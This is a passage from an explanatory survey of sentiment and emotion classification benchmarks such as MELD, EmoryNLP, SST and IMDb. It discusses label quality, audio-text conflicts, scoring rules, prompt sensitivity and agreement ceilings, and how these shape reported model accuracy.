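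Short lines give a text-only model even less information. About 42% of the lines in MELD have fewer than five words, and many of these are replies such as "yeah", "okay" and "no", which can express almost any emotion. The annotators could hear how the actors said these replies.

### The first scores

Poria and colleagues tested several neural networks on MELD. The best was DialogueRNN, which tracks each speaker's state through the dialogue. The table shows its F1 scores for sentiment, in per cent.

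| Input | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 54.35 | 60.10 | 74.94 | 66.10 |
| Audio | 25.47 | 45.53 | 62.33 | 49.61 |
| Text and audio | 54.29 | 58.18 | 78.40 | 67.56 |

For comparison, a program that labels every line neutral would have an accuracy of 48.1% and a weighted F1 of 31.3. The neutral class is both the largest and the easiest to classify, which raises the score of 67.56 considerably. The unweighted average of the three class scores is 63.6.

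Adding the voice raised the weighted F1 by only 1.5 points. All the gain came from neutral lines, while the score for negative lines fell by two points. The voice may have helped the network detect that a character felt something, but not whether the feeling was pleasant. The researchers did not use the video because finding the speaker's face among several people was too difficult. The network's input therefore lacked the frown that helps explain the label for "Great, now he is waving back".

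The same network had a weighted F1 of 60.25 on the seven emotions. The sentiment score is higher partly because the task has fewer classes and doesn't count confusion among the four negative emotions as an error.

### EmoryNLP: a different list of emotions

Zahiri and Choi (2017), in *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, labelled 12,606 lines from the first four seasons of *Friends*. The labels in their dataset, now known as EmoryNLP, are sad, mad, scared, powerful, peaceful, joyful and neutral. The six emotions come from the "feeling wheel" that Gloria Willcox published in 1982.

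Four crowd workers read each scene without video. At first they chose from 37 labels, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.008. After a quarter of the work, Zahiri and Choi cut the list to seven labels, and kappa rose to about 0.14. They attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of emotions and suggest that sound and pictures would have helped. In their sample scene, one worker labelled Joey's "Oh my god" as joyful, one as sad and two as scared.

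A label needed only two votes out of four if the other two workers disagreed with each other. This voting rule settled about three quarters of the lines. The rest were split two against two or had four different answers, and for these the researchers used the answer of the worker who had matched the majority most closely on other lines. For 1,184 lines (9%), the gold label is therefore an answer that only one of the four workers gave.

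EmoryNLP also has a three-way grouping. Joyful, peaceful and powerful count as positive, and sad, mad and scared as negative. Although its lines come from the same series as MELD's, the balance of sentiment is very different.

| Dataset | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 23% | 47% | 31% |
| EmoryNLP | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The lists of emotions probably explain most of the difference, though MELD and EmoryNLP also sample different scenes. Zahiri and Choi note that annotators often confused peaceful and powerful with neutral. A calm, friendly line can be "peaceful" in EmoryNLP and count as positive, while the only MELD label for it is neutral. EmoryNLP has no label for surprise. A model trained on one dataset could therefore do badly on the other even if it interpreted every line correctly.

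Zahiri and Choi's best model classified 54% of the lines correctly with the three-way labels. Always answering "positive" would give 44% on their test set.

### Clips that do not match their lines

MELD's labels depend on the clips, so errors in the clips matter. Wang and Beigi (2025), in *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning*, checked the clips by transcribing the audio with a speech recognition program and comparing the result with MELD's transcript. MELD gives one line as "Yeah!", but the program transcribed it as "Yeah, it really has been great, too." If the annotators watched the same clip, they judged a whole cheerful sentence, while a text model gets one word.

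Wang and Beigi removed lines whose two transcripts differed too much, inaudible lines, and lines for which they found no picture of the speaker's face, as in some telephone scenes. Of the 13,708 lines, 10,244 passed all the checks, including 1,966 of the 2,610 in the test set.

The quarter of MELD that Wang and Beigi removed may include correctly labelled lines, since a character who speaks off camera can still sound angry. The transcript check is also more likely to reject short lines, because one extra word changes a large share of the text. Wang and Beigi state that mismatched audio and text account for most of the removed lines, but they give no full breakdown. On the remaining lines, their model classified 58.1% of the emotions correctly from text, 62.5% from text and audio, and 64.8% from text, audio and the face. They did not run the model on the full dataset, so the effect of the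 cleaning on accuracy is unknown.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoS*, found other faults in MELD. Canned laughter covers some of the speech, and some clips appear twice with different emotion labels. They kept 5,000 of the clearer clips, had three annotators examine them, and combined the answers with a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable annotators. This changed 24.2% of the emotion labels. Guo and colleagues attribute only a small fraction of the changes to plain errors. The method's confidence in the new label was below 0.7 for more than half of the lines, so many of the changes may replace one defensible answer with another.

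### When the words and the voice disagree

Newer models can process recordings directly, which should help with lines like "Great, now he is waving back". In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tested this on MELD's test set with OpenAI's GPT-audio. They gave the model each line without the rest of the dialogue and asked for one of the seven emotions.

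Giving the model the recording as well as the transcript did not improve overall accuracy, and clearly reduced it with the longer of two prompts. With a minimal prompt, the model was right on 59.7% of the lines from the transcript alone and 58.0% with the recording added. The longer prompt described each emotion and explained what to do when words and voice conflict. With that prompt, accuracy was 60.6% from the transcript alone and 54.0% with the recording added.

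Jing and Laban measured the emotion of the words with a dictionary, so the comparison leaves out 536 of the 2,610 test lines, in which no word had an entry. These lines, such as "Okay" and "What?", averaged 2.4 words, and the voice recording might have helped more on them than on longer lines.

For the other lines, the researchers placed the words and the voice on the same three scales (pleasantness, intensity and dominance) and calculated the distance between them. In 23.9% of the lines they classed as conflicting, the voice matched the gold emotion while the words matched a different one. A text-only model is unlikely to label such lines correctly unless the surrounding dialogue reveals the emotion. The share was only about 3% in a collection of acted sentences written to express particular emotions.

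With the recording and the minimal prompt, GPT-audio's accuracy was 54.9% on conflicting lines and 59.7% on the others. But it also did somewhat worse on conflicting lines when it had only the transcript, and the voice can't explain that gap. The difference between the recording and transcript conditions was not statistically significant on MELD, and the effect disappeared when Jing and Laban measured the voices with another program. Conflicting lines may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

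Experiments that deliberately use clips where words and voice conflict give clearer results. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used sarcastic clips in which the words express one emotion and the voice another. Five models received both the recording and the transcript, and their accuracy ranged from 36.0% to 42.6%. Always choosing the most common emotion would have given 39.0%.

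The same researchers also tested models on recordings of neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, identified 34.0% of the emotions from the recording alone but only 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The transcript only repeated words the model could already hear, so it must have drawn attention away from the voice. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, improved from 34.9% to 41.7% when given the transcript.

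Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for text in a later paper, *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*. They paired recordings with text that contradicted the speaker's emotion, sarcasm or sex, and on average the models followed the text in 78% of cases. One model, Qwen2-Audio, usually accepted a false written claim about the speaker's sex, even though the researchers could read the correct answer from its internal signals with perfect accuracy. Whether the same holds for emotion is less certain, because a speaker's sex is much easier to hear.

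MELD is a weak test of this ability. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicts between tone and words in MELD as infrequent and uncontrolled. The paper introduces a separate set of 378 synthetic clips, such as a bored voice saying "Happy birthday to you, this is a gift for you". If such conflicts are rare in MELD, a model that ignores the voice can still score well there. Reporting accuracy separately for lines whose labels changed between EmotionLines and MELD, such as "This guy fell asleep!", would be more informative, although some of those labels changed only because different people chose them.

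## How categories, prompts and scoring rules change the accuracy figure

After the gold labels are final, a researcher still has to decide which categories to count, how to treat answers that are nearly right, what to ask the model, and how to turn its reply into a label. Some of these decisions can change the reported accuracy by twenty points or more, even when the model's answers stay the same.

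### One set of answers, several scores

Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify 150,030 phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, after leaving out those with fewer than 20 characters. They turned the treebank's averaged human ratings into three classes by cutting the scale at 0.4 and 0.6. The prompt told GPT-4o to choose positive, negative or neutral, to justify its choice, and to use nothing beyond the text. The table shows how its answers compare with the human labels. (The cells add up to one phrase fewer than the stated total.)

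| Human label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 35,349 | 7,203 | 230 | 42,782 |
| Neutral | 14,408 | 39,082 | 3,990 | 57,480 |
| Positive | 2,505 | 15,601 | 31,661 | 49,767 |

GPT-4o matched the human label on 106,092 phrases, an accuracy of 70.7%. It rarely confused praise with criticism, though the accuracy figure alone doesn't show this. On the 69,745 phrases where both the human label and GPT-4o's answer were positive or negative, the two agreed 96.1% of the time (67,010 phrases).

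The 96.1% figure overstates GPT-4o's accuracy because it excludes phrases that GPT-4o called neutral. A model could raise this figure by answering "neutral" whenever it was unsure. SST-2 excludes only phrases that human raters scored as neutral. Under that rule, 92,549 phrases remain, and GPT-4o called 22,804 of them neutral.

Nobody knows how GPT-4o would have classified those 22,804 phrases if the prompt had offered only two labels. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, its accuracy would have been 67,010 / 92,549 = 72.4% if it had got them all wrong, about 84.7% if it had guessed at random, and 97.0% if it had got them all right. That range of almost 25 points is about as wide as ChatGPT's gap between film reviews and tweets in 2023.

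Other common rules give further figures for the same answers.

| Scoring rule | Phrases counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, three classes | 150,029 | 70.7% |
| Weighted F1 | 150,029 | 70.8% |
| Macro F1 | 150,029 | 71.3% |
| Average F1 of positive and negative (SemEval's main score until 2016) | 150,029 | 74.2% |
| Two classes, neutral answers counted as wrong | 92,549 | 72.4% |
| Two classes, neutral answers left out | 69,745 | 96.1% |

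The choice of average hardly matters here because the three classes are similar in size and GPT-4o does moderately well on all of them. The treatment of the neutral class matters far more.

GPT-4o also leaned towards negative labels. It labelled 52,262 phrases negative, compared with 42,782 in the human labels, and 35,881 positive, compared with 49,767. In 74% of disagreements, its label was more negative than the human one. Messerschmidt and colleagues report that agreement was highest for negative phrases (82.6%) and lowest for positive ones (63.6%). They attribute this to the negative phrases, which tend to be longer and so give the model more information. A general lean towards negative answers would also produce this pattern. Comparing phrases of equal length across the classes would help separate the two explanations.

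### Phrases near the cut

GPT-4o's answer and the human label had opposite polarity on only 2,735 phrases. GPT-4o answered "positive" for 230 phrases that humans had labelled negative, and "negative" for 2,505 that humans had labelled positive.

One of the 230 is "Shrewd feminist fairy tale", which has a human score of 0.39. If it had three ratings, as most phrases did, the label would have been neutral had one worker set the slider one step higher. GPT-4o's answer would then have been one class off in a three-class test and excluded from a two-class test. "Shrewd" is usually praise for a film, so many readers would agree with GPT-4o anyway.

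Some of the published examples fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. "A ravishing consciousness-raiser if a bit draggy at times" has a score of 0.41, which should make it neutral, but the study lists it as negative. The count of 230 may therefore be slightly too high.

Other contradictions are plain mistakes by GPT-4o. It answered "positive" for "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit", which the annotators had scored 0.09.

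To find out why the labels diverged, two of the researchers read 457 of the disputed phrases. They classed 175 as contextual, meaning that the label depends on something outside the text. For example, a phrase may say that only young viewers will enjoy the film, or compare the film with another work, as in "The video game is a lot more fun than the film". GPT-4o labelled that phrase positive, perhaps because it praises the game. The researchers classed the other 282 as linguistic. These include contradictory wording (72 phrases), comparisons such as similes and metaphors (46), sarcasm (30) and double negation (6). Another 103 went into a category called "other", and many of those are short fragments whose sentiment the reader has to guess.

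Several disputed phrases also fit the distinction between evaluation and the character of an event. For example, "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" praises a film about something bad. GPT-4o answered "negative", while the annotators gave the phrase a score of 0.8.

Messerschmidt and colleagues sorted the disputed phrases but not a sample on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed, so the sorting doesn't establish what caused the disputes. If 7% of the agreed phrases were also sarcastic, sarcasm would not explain the disputes.

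The two researchers also judged each of the 457 phrases themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 71% of the phrases it had labeled positive, but on only 18% of those it had labeled negative. Much of this difference may come from how they selected the phrases. They included every phrase with a negative human label, even if its score was just below 0.4, but included phrases with a positive human label only if the score was about 0.8 or higher. They therefore overruled the annotators mostly where the annotators' ratings could be close to neutral.

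### Near misses on an ordered scale

Sentiment labels have an order, but accuracy measures only exact matches. Of GPT-4o's 43,937 disagreements with the human labels, 94% were between neighbouring classes, such as neutral and positive. Each of these lowers accuracy as much as an answer of "positive" for a negative phrase.

The problem grows with the number of grades. On a five-point scale such as SST-5's, a model that answers "positive" for a "very positive" sentence gets no more credit than one that answers "very negative". Two other measures take the order into account. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's grade and the gold grade:

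mean absolute error = (sum of |model's grade − gold grade|) / number of texts.

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the texts matches the order given by the gold labels. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

Suppose two models grade five reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The first avoids extreme grades. The second grades four reviews correctly but gives the most positive review a 1.

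| Gold grade | Mild model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | 60% | 80% |
| **Mean absolute error** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Rank correlation** | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The erratic model is more accurate but does worse on both of the other measures. The mild model would be better for a company that wants to read its worst reviews first.

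ChatGPT's 48.0% accuracy on SST-5 could therefore reflect different kinds of error. If ChatGPT mostly chose "positive" where the gold label was "very positive", because SST-5's labels are about a grade stronger than the words the annotators chose, its rank correlation would be high and its mean absolute error well below one grade. If it often confused praise with criticism, both figures would be poor. Reporting both with accuracy would show which kind of error was more common.

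Each measure has weaknesses. Mean absolute error assumes that the step from neutral to positive is as large as the step from positive to very positive, which nobody has established for these labels. It can also make a model that always picks the middle class look better than it is. On the treebank phrases, with the three classes numbered −1, 0 and 1, GPT-4o has a mean absolute error of 0.31. A program that always answered "neutral" would have an error of 0.62 and never be off by more than one step. Rank correlation ignores a constant shift, so a model that graded every review one point too low could still score 1 while overcounting unhappy customers.

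### Accuracy, macro F1 and weighted F1

When the classes differ in size, the method of averaging scores across them can change which model ranks first. Suppose two models classify 100 tweets, of which 60 are neutral, 30 negative and 10 positive. The cautious model answers "neutral" unless the sentiment is obvious, while the bold model answers "positive" or "negative" on slight evidence. The table shows how many tweets in each class received each answer, in the order negative / neutral / positive.

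| Gold label | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (30) | 14 / 16 / 0 | 24 / 5 / 1 |
| Neutral (60) | 2 / 58 / 0 | 11 / 41 / 8 |
| Positive (10) | 0 / 9 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| **Accuracy** | 73% | 72% |
| **Weighted F1** | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| **Macro F1** | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The cautious model has higher accuracy because most of the tweets are neutral and it gets nearly all of those right. It finds only one of the ten positive tweets, so its F1 for that class is 0.18. That low score has a weight of one third in macro F1 but only one tenth in weighted F1, so the bold model leads by 0.14 on macro F1 and by 0.04 on weighted F1.

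None of the three figures is enough to determine which model is better for a given job. A customer service team that wants to catch complaints would prefer the bold model, which finds 24 of the 30 negative tweets instead of 14 but raises 12 false alarms instead of 2. If each false alarm takes up an hour of someone's time, the team might choose differently.

Such reversals also happen with real models, though usually by small margins. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models on five classification datasets, including SST-5. Averaged over the five, Qwen 3.5 9B had higher accuracy than the larger Qwen 3 32B (0.751 versus 0.749) but lower macro F1 (0.741 versus 0.746). These gaps are too small to justify choosing either model over the other.

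### Matching free answers to labels

All these scores depend on knowing which label the model chose. Chat models reply in sentences, so someone has to convert each reply into a label, and this step can go wrong.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Possess Sensitive to Sentiment?*, reported much lower accuracy on IMDb than other researchers had. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 58%, although Zhang and colleagues had measured 94.2% for a model of the same name. GPT-4o scored 62%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

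Their procedure had four steps:

1. The prompt told the model to act as a film critic, classify the review as "positive" or "negative", and add a brief description of the film.
2. A second model converted the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. The same model converted each permitted label into an embedding.
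4. A program chose the label whose embedding was most similar to that of the reply.

The procedure also allows for collecting several replies to the same prompt instead of one.

The fourth step seems the most likely source of error. Suppose the model replies, "Positive. A bleak, harrowing film about grief and cruelty." A human reader would take the label from the first word, but the embedding represents the whole reply, including the description that the prompt asked for, so it might be closer to "negative". The embeddings of "positive" and "negative" may also be close together, because people use the two words in similar contexts, in which case small differences in wording could decide the label.

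Liu and colleagues also tested the models on Sentiment140. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | IMDb | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 71 |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 72 | 77 |

By these figures, five of the six models score higher on tweets than on film reviews, which reverses the usual gap. If anything, the Sentiment140 prompt should have lowered accuracy on tweets, because it asked the model, in the role of a psychologist, to analyse and describe the tweet's "general sentiment" without naming any labels. The paper also doesn't specify whether the test tweets' labels came from emoticons or human readers, so it is unclear what a correct answer means.

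For GPT-4 on Sentiment140, the paper reports a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.73. F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall if all three are averaged the same way, so either the averaging differs or one of the numbers is wrong.

The other problem appears in a test of prompts that asked for a film critic with a "more positive" or "more negative" attitude. With either prompt, ByteDance's two Doubao models had a precision of about 0.25, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of about 0.33 on IMDb. A program that gives every review the same label would produce these values. Averaged over the two classes, its recall is 0.50 (1 and 0), its precision is 0.25 (0.50 and 0) and its F1 is 0.33 (0.67 and 0). Almost every review therefore seems to have ended up with the same label, either because the models gave nearly the same verdict on every film or because the matching step turned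 different replies into one label.

The published results don't show which it was, because Liu and colleagues did not score the same replies in a second way. The embedding step is a plausible but untested explanation for the low scores, and an error in the code or in the pairing of labels with reviews could also have lowered them. The prompt asked for replies such as "positive, this movie looks wonderful!", so scoring only the first word of each reply would be an easy check. If that gave an accuracy above 90%, the matching was at fault. Until someone does this, the 58% and 62% are poor evidence of how well these models classify film reviews.

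Researchers have shown the effect of answer matching directly on other kinds of benchmark. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve question formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the formats, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when a program compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. When another language model judged whether the written answers matched the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Human readers checked a sample of the judge's decisions and mostly agreed with them. None of the six benchmarks tests sentiment, but the result makes it more plausible that a matching rule could lower a model's accuracy by thirty points.

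### Prompt wording and answer format

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested two styles of prompt on SST-2 and other datasets, with ten wordings of each. The minimal style put the sentence before an unfinished line such as "My feedback to the film is". The instruction style named the task and the two labels. The models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

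The researchers scored the answers in two ways. In the first, a program searched the reply for "positive" and "negative" and counted the reply as a failure if it contained neither word or both. With minimal prompts, the models often did no better than chance by this rule because they continued the review. The second method ignored the reply and compared how probable the two words were as the next word. Almost any prompt yields a label this way, but with minimal prompts Llama 3.1 8B gave the label words probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the score depended on a choice between two words the model would almost never have written.

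Instruction prompts usually gave higher and steadier scores, although some older or smaller models did worse with them on SST-2. Adding two solved examples per class removed most of the remaining variation. Pecher and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from prompts that don't explain the task.

Scores still vary somewhat between clear prompts. *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) compares four wordings of a prompt for labeling sentences from interviews with Japanese Americans as positive, negative or neutral with ChatGPT. Without solved examples in the prompt, a concise wording had an average F1 of 82.3%, and another had 77.2%.

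Larger changes to the prompt can have larger effects, even on film reviews. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on SST-2 was 85% with the basic prompt and 95% with one that included a worked example of step-by-step reasoning. The same kind of prompt made no significant difference for GPT-4o-mini, which was six points ahead of Gemini with the basic prompt but would be two points behind if each model used its best prompt.

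In that study, adding a single neutral example to the prompt for German tweets raised the share of neutral tweets that Gemini labeled correctly from 37% to 51%, and its overall accuracy from 52% to 59%. But the share it labeled correctly fell from 94% to 88% for negative tweets and from 65% to 62% for positive ones. The example apparently made Gemini more likely to answer "neutral" in general. This raised accuracy because neutral tweets were common, and might have lowered it on a test set with few of them.

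The form of the label also affects accuracy. Cook and Song replaced the label names with single letters, so that a model answered "A" instead of "very negative". Researchers often do this because letters are easy to extract. With letters, average accuracy over nine models fell from 72.4% to 67.1% for plain-text answers, and from 72.3% to 68.6% for answers in JSON, a structured data format. In plain text, Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, lost less than one point, while Qwen 3 8B lost almost nine. A comparison that uses letter codes may therefore exaggerate the advantage of stronger models. These averages cover all five datasets, and the loss on SST-5 alone could be different.

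The order in which a program searches for SST-5 labels also matters, because "very positive" contains "positive". Cook and Song searched for the longest label first, so that their program would not record a "very positive" answer as "positive".

A model can have nearly equal accuracy in two answer formats and still get many different items right. With Qwen 3 14B, Cook and Song compared JSON answers that the model wrote freely with answers that a program restricted to the permitted labels. On SST-5, the restriction turned 8.9% of the sentences from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 1.4 points even though the result changed for about one sentence in six. Anyone who studies which sentences a model gets wrong should check that the errors persist in another format.

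### Repeated runs

Asking the same question again can also change the answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the most probable word, but *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which is about data analysis, found that repeated runs could differ even then.

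Over a whole test set, however, these differences tend to cancel out. Cook and Song asked each model for ten answers per text at a temperature of 0.5 and took the most frequent one. Average accuracy was 72.4%, the same as for single answers at a temperature of zero. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports similar results for two tasks that involve judging scientific papers. Ten runs on 100 items agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89 on one task and 0.76 on the other, and a majority vote raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. Numeric ratings can also be stable. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to having models rate words, reports that two runs usually had a correlation above 0.96. Even with a correlation that high, one run could give systematically lower ratings than the other.

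Voting can even lower the score. In the study with the German tweets, the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini three times on each SST-2 sentence with step-by-step reasoning and took the majority answer. Weighted F1 was 6 to 11 points lower than with a single answer to the basic prompt, because the model repeated the same mistakes and the majority answer was therefore still wrong.

Close agreement between ten runs of one prompt is weak evidence that a score is reliable, since another wording might move it by five points. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) recommends testing several prompts and combining their results. When two models are compared, publishing the score for each prompt would also show readers whether the same model scores higher on every prompt.

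## Disagreement between annotators and the highest score it allows

Even a perfect reader would not score 100% on most sentiment benchmarks. Some gold labels are mistakes. Almost anyone would object to a scathing film review labeled "positive", and the benchmark's makers can correct it. But some people would call the invented tweet about landing late in Leeds negative and others neutral, and a new group of annotators would probably split in much the same way. Changing the label would not solve this, because any single label will contradict some careful readers.

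### Wrong labels in IMDb

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets, including the IMDb test set. To avoid paying people to reread all 25,000 IMDb reviews, they trained a simple text classifier and picked out the 1,310 reviews whose labels it contradicted most strongly. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then read each of these and chose positive, negative, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

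| Workers' verdict | Reviews | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | 585 | 2.3% |
| The opposite label is right | 173 | 0.7% |
| No majority for either label | 552 | 2.2% |

By this rule, 725 labels (2.9%) are wrong, although a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of them. IMDb's labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so a "wrong" label may correctly record a low rating given with a mostly favourable text.

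A perfect reader who agreed with the workers would be marked wrong on all 173 reviews in the second row and about half of the 552 in the third, for a score of 98.2%. In 2023, Flan-UL2 scored 97.4% on Zhang and colleagues' sample of 500 reviews, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. If the 98.2% estimate is right, models have had little room to improve on IMDb since then.

The true share of wrong labels could be higher, because nobody checked the other 23,690 reviews. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts check a sample of unflagged photographs in ImageNet, an image benchmark, their estimate of its wrong labels rose from 6% to about 20%. A rise that large is unlikely for IMDb, which has only two labels, while many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are easily confused. Models that never trained on IMDb's labels also match 94% to 97% of them, which they would be unlikely to do if a fifth were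 wrong.

Models can also learn a benchmark's mistakes. Of 34 image models, the one that best matched the original labels of the mislabelled photographs ranked 29th when researchers scored the same photographs with corrected labels. They did not repeat this test with text, but a model that scores 99% on IMDb after fine-tuning on it might have learned which reviews have odd ratings.

### Calculating the agreement ceiling

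The agreement ceiling is the highest score a perfect reader can expect when annotators disagree. If 60% of people would call a text negative, 30% neutral and 10% positive, the best answer is "negative", which matches one randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time. A perfect reader can't do better, because even one who knows these shares can't know which people the benchmark's makers will hire.

Most benchmarks combine several votes. With three annotators who vote independently, the possible results are:

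| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for negative | 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 | 0.648 |
| Majority for neutral | 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 | 0.216 |
| Majority for positive | 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 | 0.028 |
| Three different votes | 6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.108 |

If the makers drop texts with three different votes, the perfect reader's expected accuracy on texts of this kind is

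0.648 / (1 − 0.108) = 0.726.

More than a quarter of the answers will count as errors, although no better answer exists.

With five annotators and the same rule, the figure rises to 79.9%. With hundreds, it would approach 100%, because more than half of all people call the text negative. The text is equally ambiguous in each case, so the highest possible score depends on the number of votes as well as on how much people disagree.

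The ceiling for a whole benchmark is an average over its texts. If everyone agrees on 70% of the texts and the rest are like the example, the ceiling with three votes per text is about 92%. A model that scores 91% can then improve by only about one point, and a half-point lead over another such model may only mean that the benchmark's makers happened to hire annotators whose labels match its predictions more often.

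The calculation assumes that the annotators are a random sample of all readers. But they may share a background or a set of instructions, and a model fine-tuned on their labels can learn their labeling habits. It could then score above a ceiling calculated for readers in general.

The rate at which two annotators agree is sometimes treated as the limit for a model, but the highest possible score can be much higher. Suppose every text has one right answer out of two, and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the texts. The majority label of three annotators is right on 89.6% of the texts, so a perfect model would match it that often. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), individual language models also generally agree more closely with the majority of three human coders than with the coders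 taken one at a time.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

In real data, researchers don't know that readers divide 60/30/10 over a text. They have to infer the shares from a few votes, and small numbers of votes hide disagreement. Three annotators would all give the example text the same label 24.4% of the time. If a researcher treated the shares among the three votes as the true shares, the estimated error of a perfect reader would average 29%, when the true figure against a random annotator is 40%.

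Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated the lowest possible error in predicting a random annotator's label on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with about 3.4 annotators each. With the labels grouped into four sentiment classes, the estimate was 22.7% when the votes were taken at face value and 32.8% with a method that corrects for small samples but tends to overcorrect. The classifier that Inoshita tested had an error of 35.0%, so it was about 12 points short of the ceiling by the first estimate and 2 points short by the second.

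Careless votes complicate the estimate further, because a wrong click looks like a different reading of the text. Adjusting for them lowered the face-value estimate to 17.9%. That is probably too low, because in simulations with similarly few votes per text, the adjustment counted some real disagreement as carelessness. Inoshita's only firm conclusion about GoEmotions is that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. The share could be much higher. More votes per text narrow the range. On another emotion dataset, with 8.5 annotators per text, the low and high estimates of the minimum error were only about 5 points apart.

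### Human baselines

Another way to estimate the highest possible score is to have new people take the test. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) did this for SST-2 as part of GLUE. Crowd workers read short instructions and practised on 20 sentences, and only those who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 sentences from the test set. Their majority answer matched the gold label on 97.8% of the sentences, compared with 94.9% for BERT, the leading model of late 2018. On sentences where all five agreed, the workers matched every gold label and BERT matched 97.5%.

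The 97.8% score comes from a majority vote, and a single person would usually do worse. If the workers had made their mistakes independently, five people who were each right on 86% of the sentences would have been enough to produce it. Real mistakes cluster on the same hard sentences, which makes voting less helpful, so the individual workers were probably more than 86% accurate. A model that scores 96% on SST-2 is below the published human baseline but may still do better than most of the workers whose votes produced that baseline.

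*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises human baselines of this kind. One of its examples, from GLUE's successor SuperGLUE, uses the majority vote of five workers on only 100 items. At 90% accuracy, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 6 points. SST-2's baseline has a margin of 1.3 points, which is still nearly half the workers' lead over BERT.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) estimated a single annotator's accuracy from the original treebank ratings. They assume that each sentence has one true label. If annotators choose it with probability a, and tend to be right on the same sentences, two of them will agree at least a² of the time. A typical annotator's accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate.

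| Benchmark | Agreement between two annotators | Highest possible accuracy of a typical annotator |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | about 88% | 93.9% |
| SST-5 | about 44% | 66.0% |

(The agreement rates are the squares of the published limits. A more cautious version of the calculation gives limits of 96.0% and 79.0%.)

ChatGPT's 48.0% on SST-5 looks less poor compared with 66% than with 100%. On SST-2, the best model in the comparison scored 97.1%, above even the cautious limit. Xu and colleagues call such models superhuman, though they calculated only 62% confidence in that verdict. The verdict also assumes that each sentence has a true label. If a sentence supports two readings, an annotator who chooses the less common one hasn't made an error, so a model doesn't show better understanding by always choosing the more common one.

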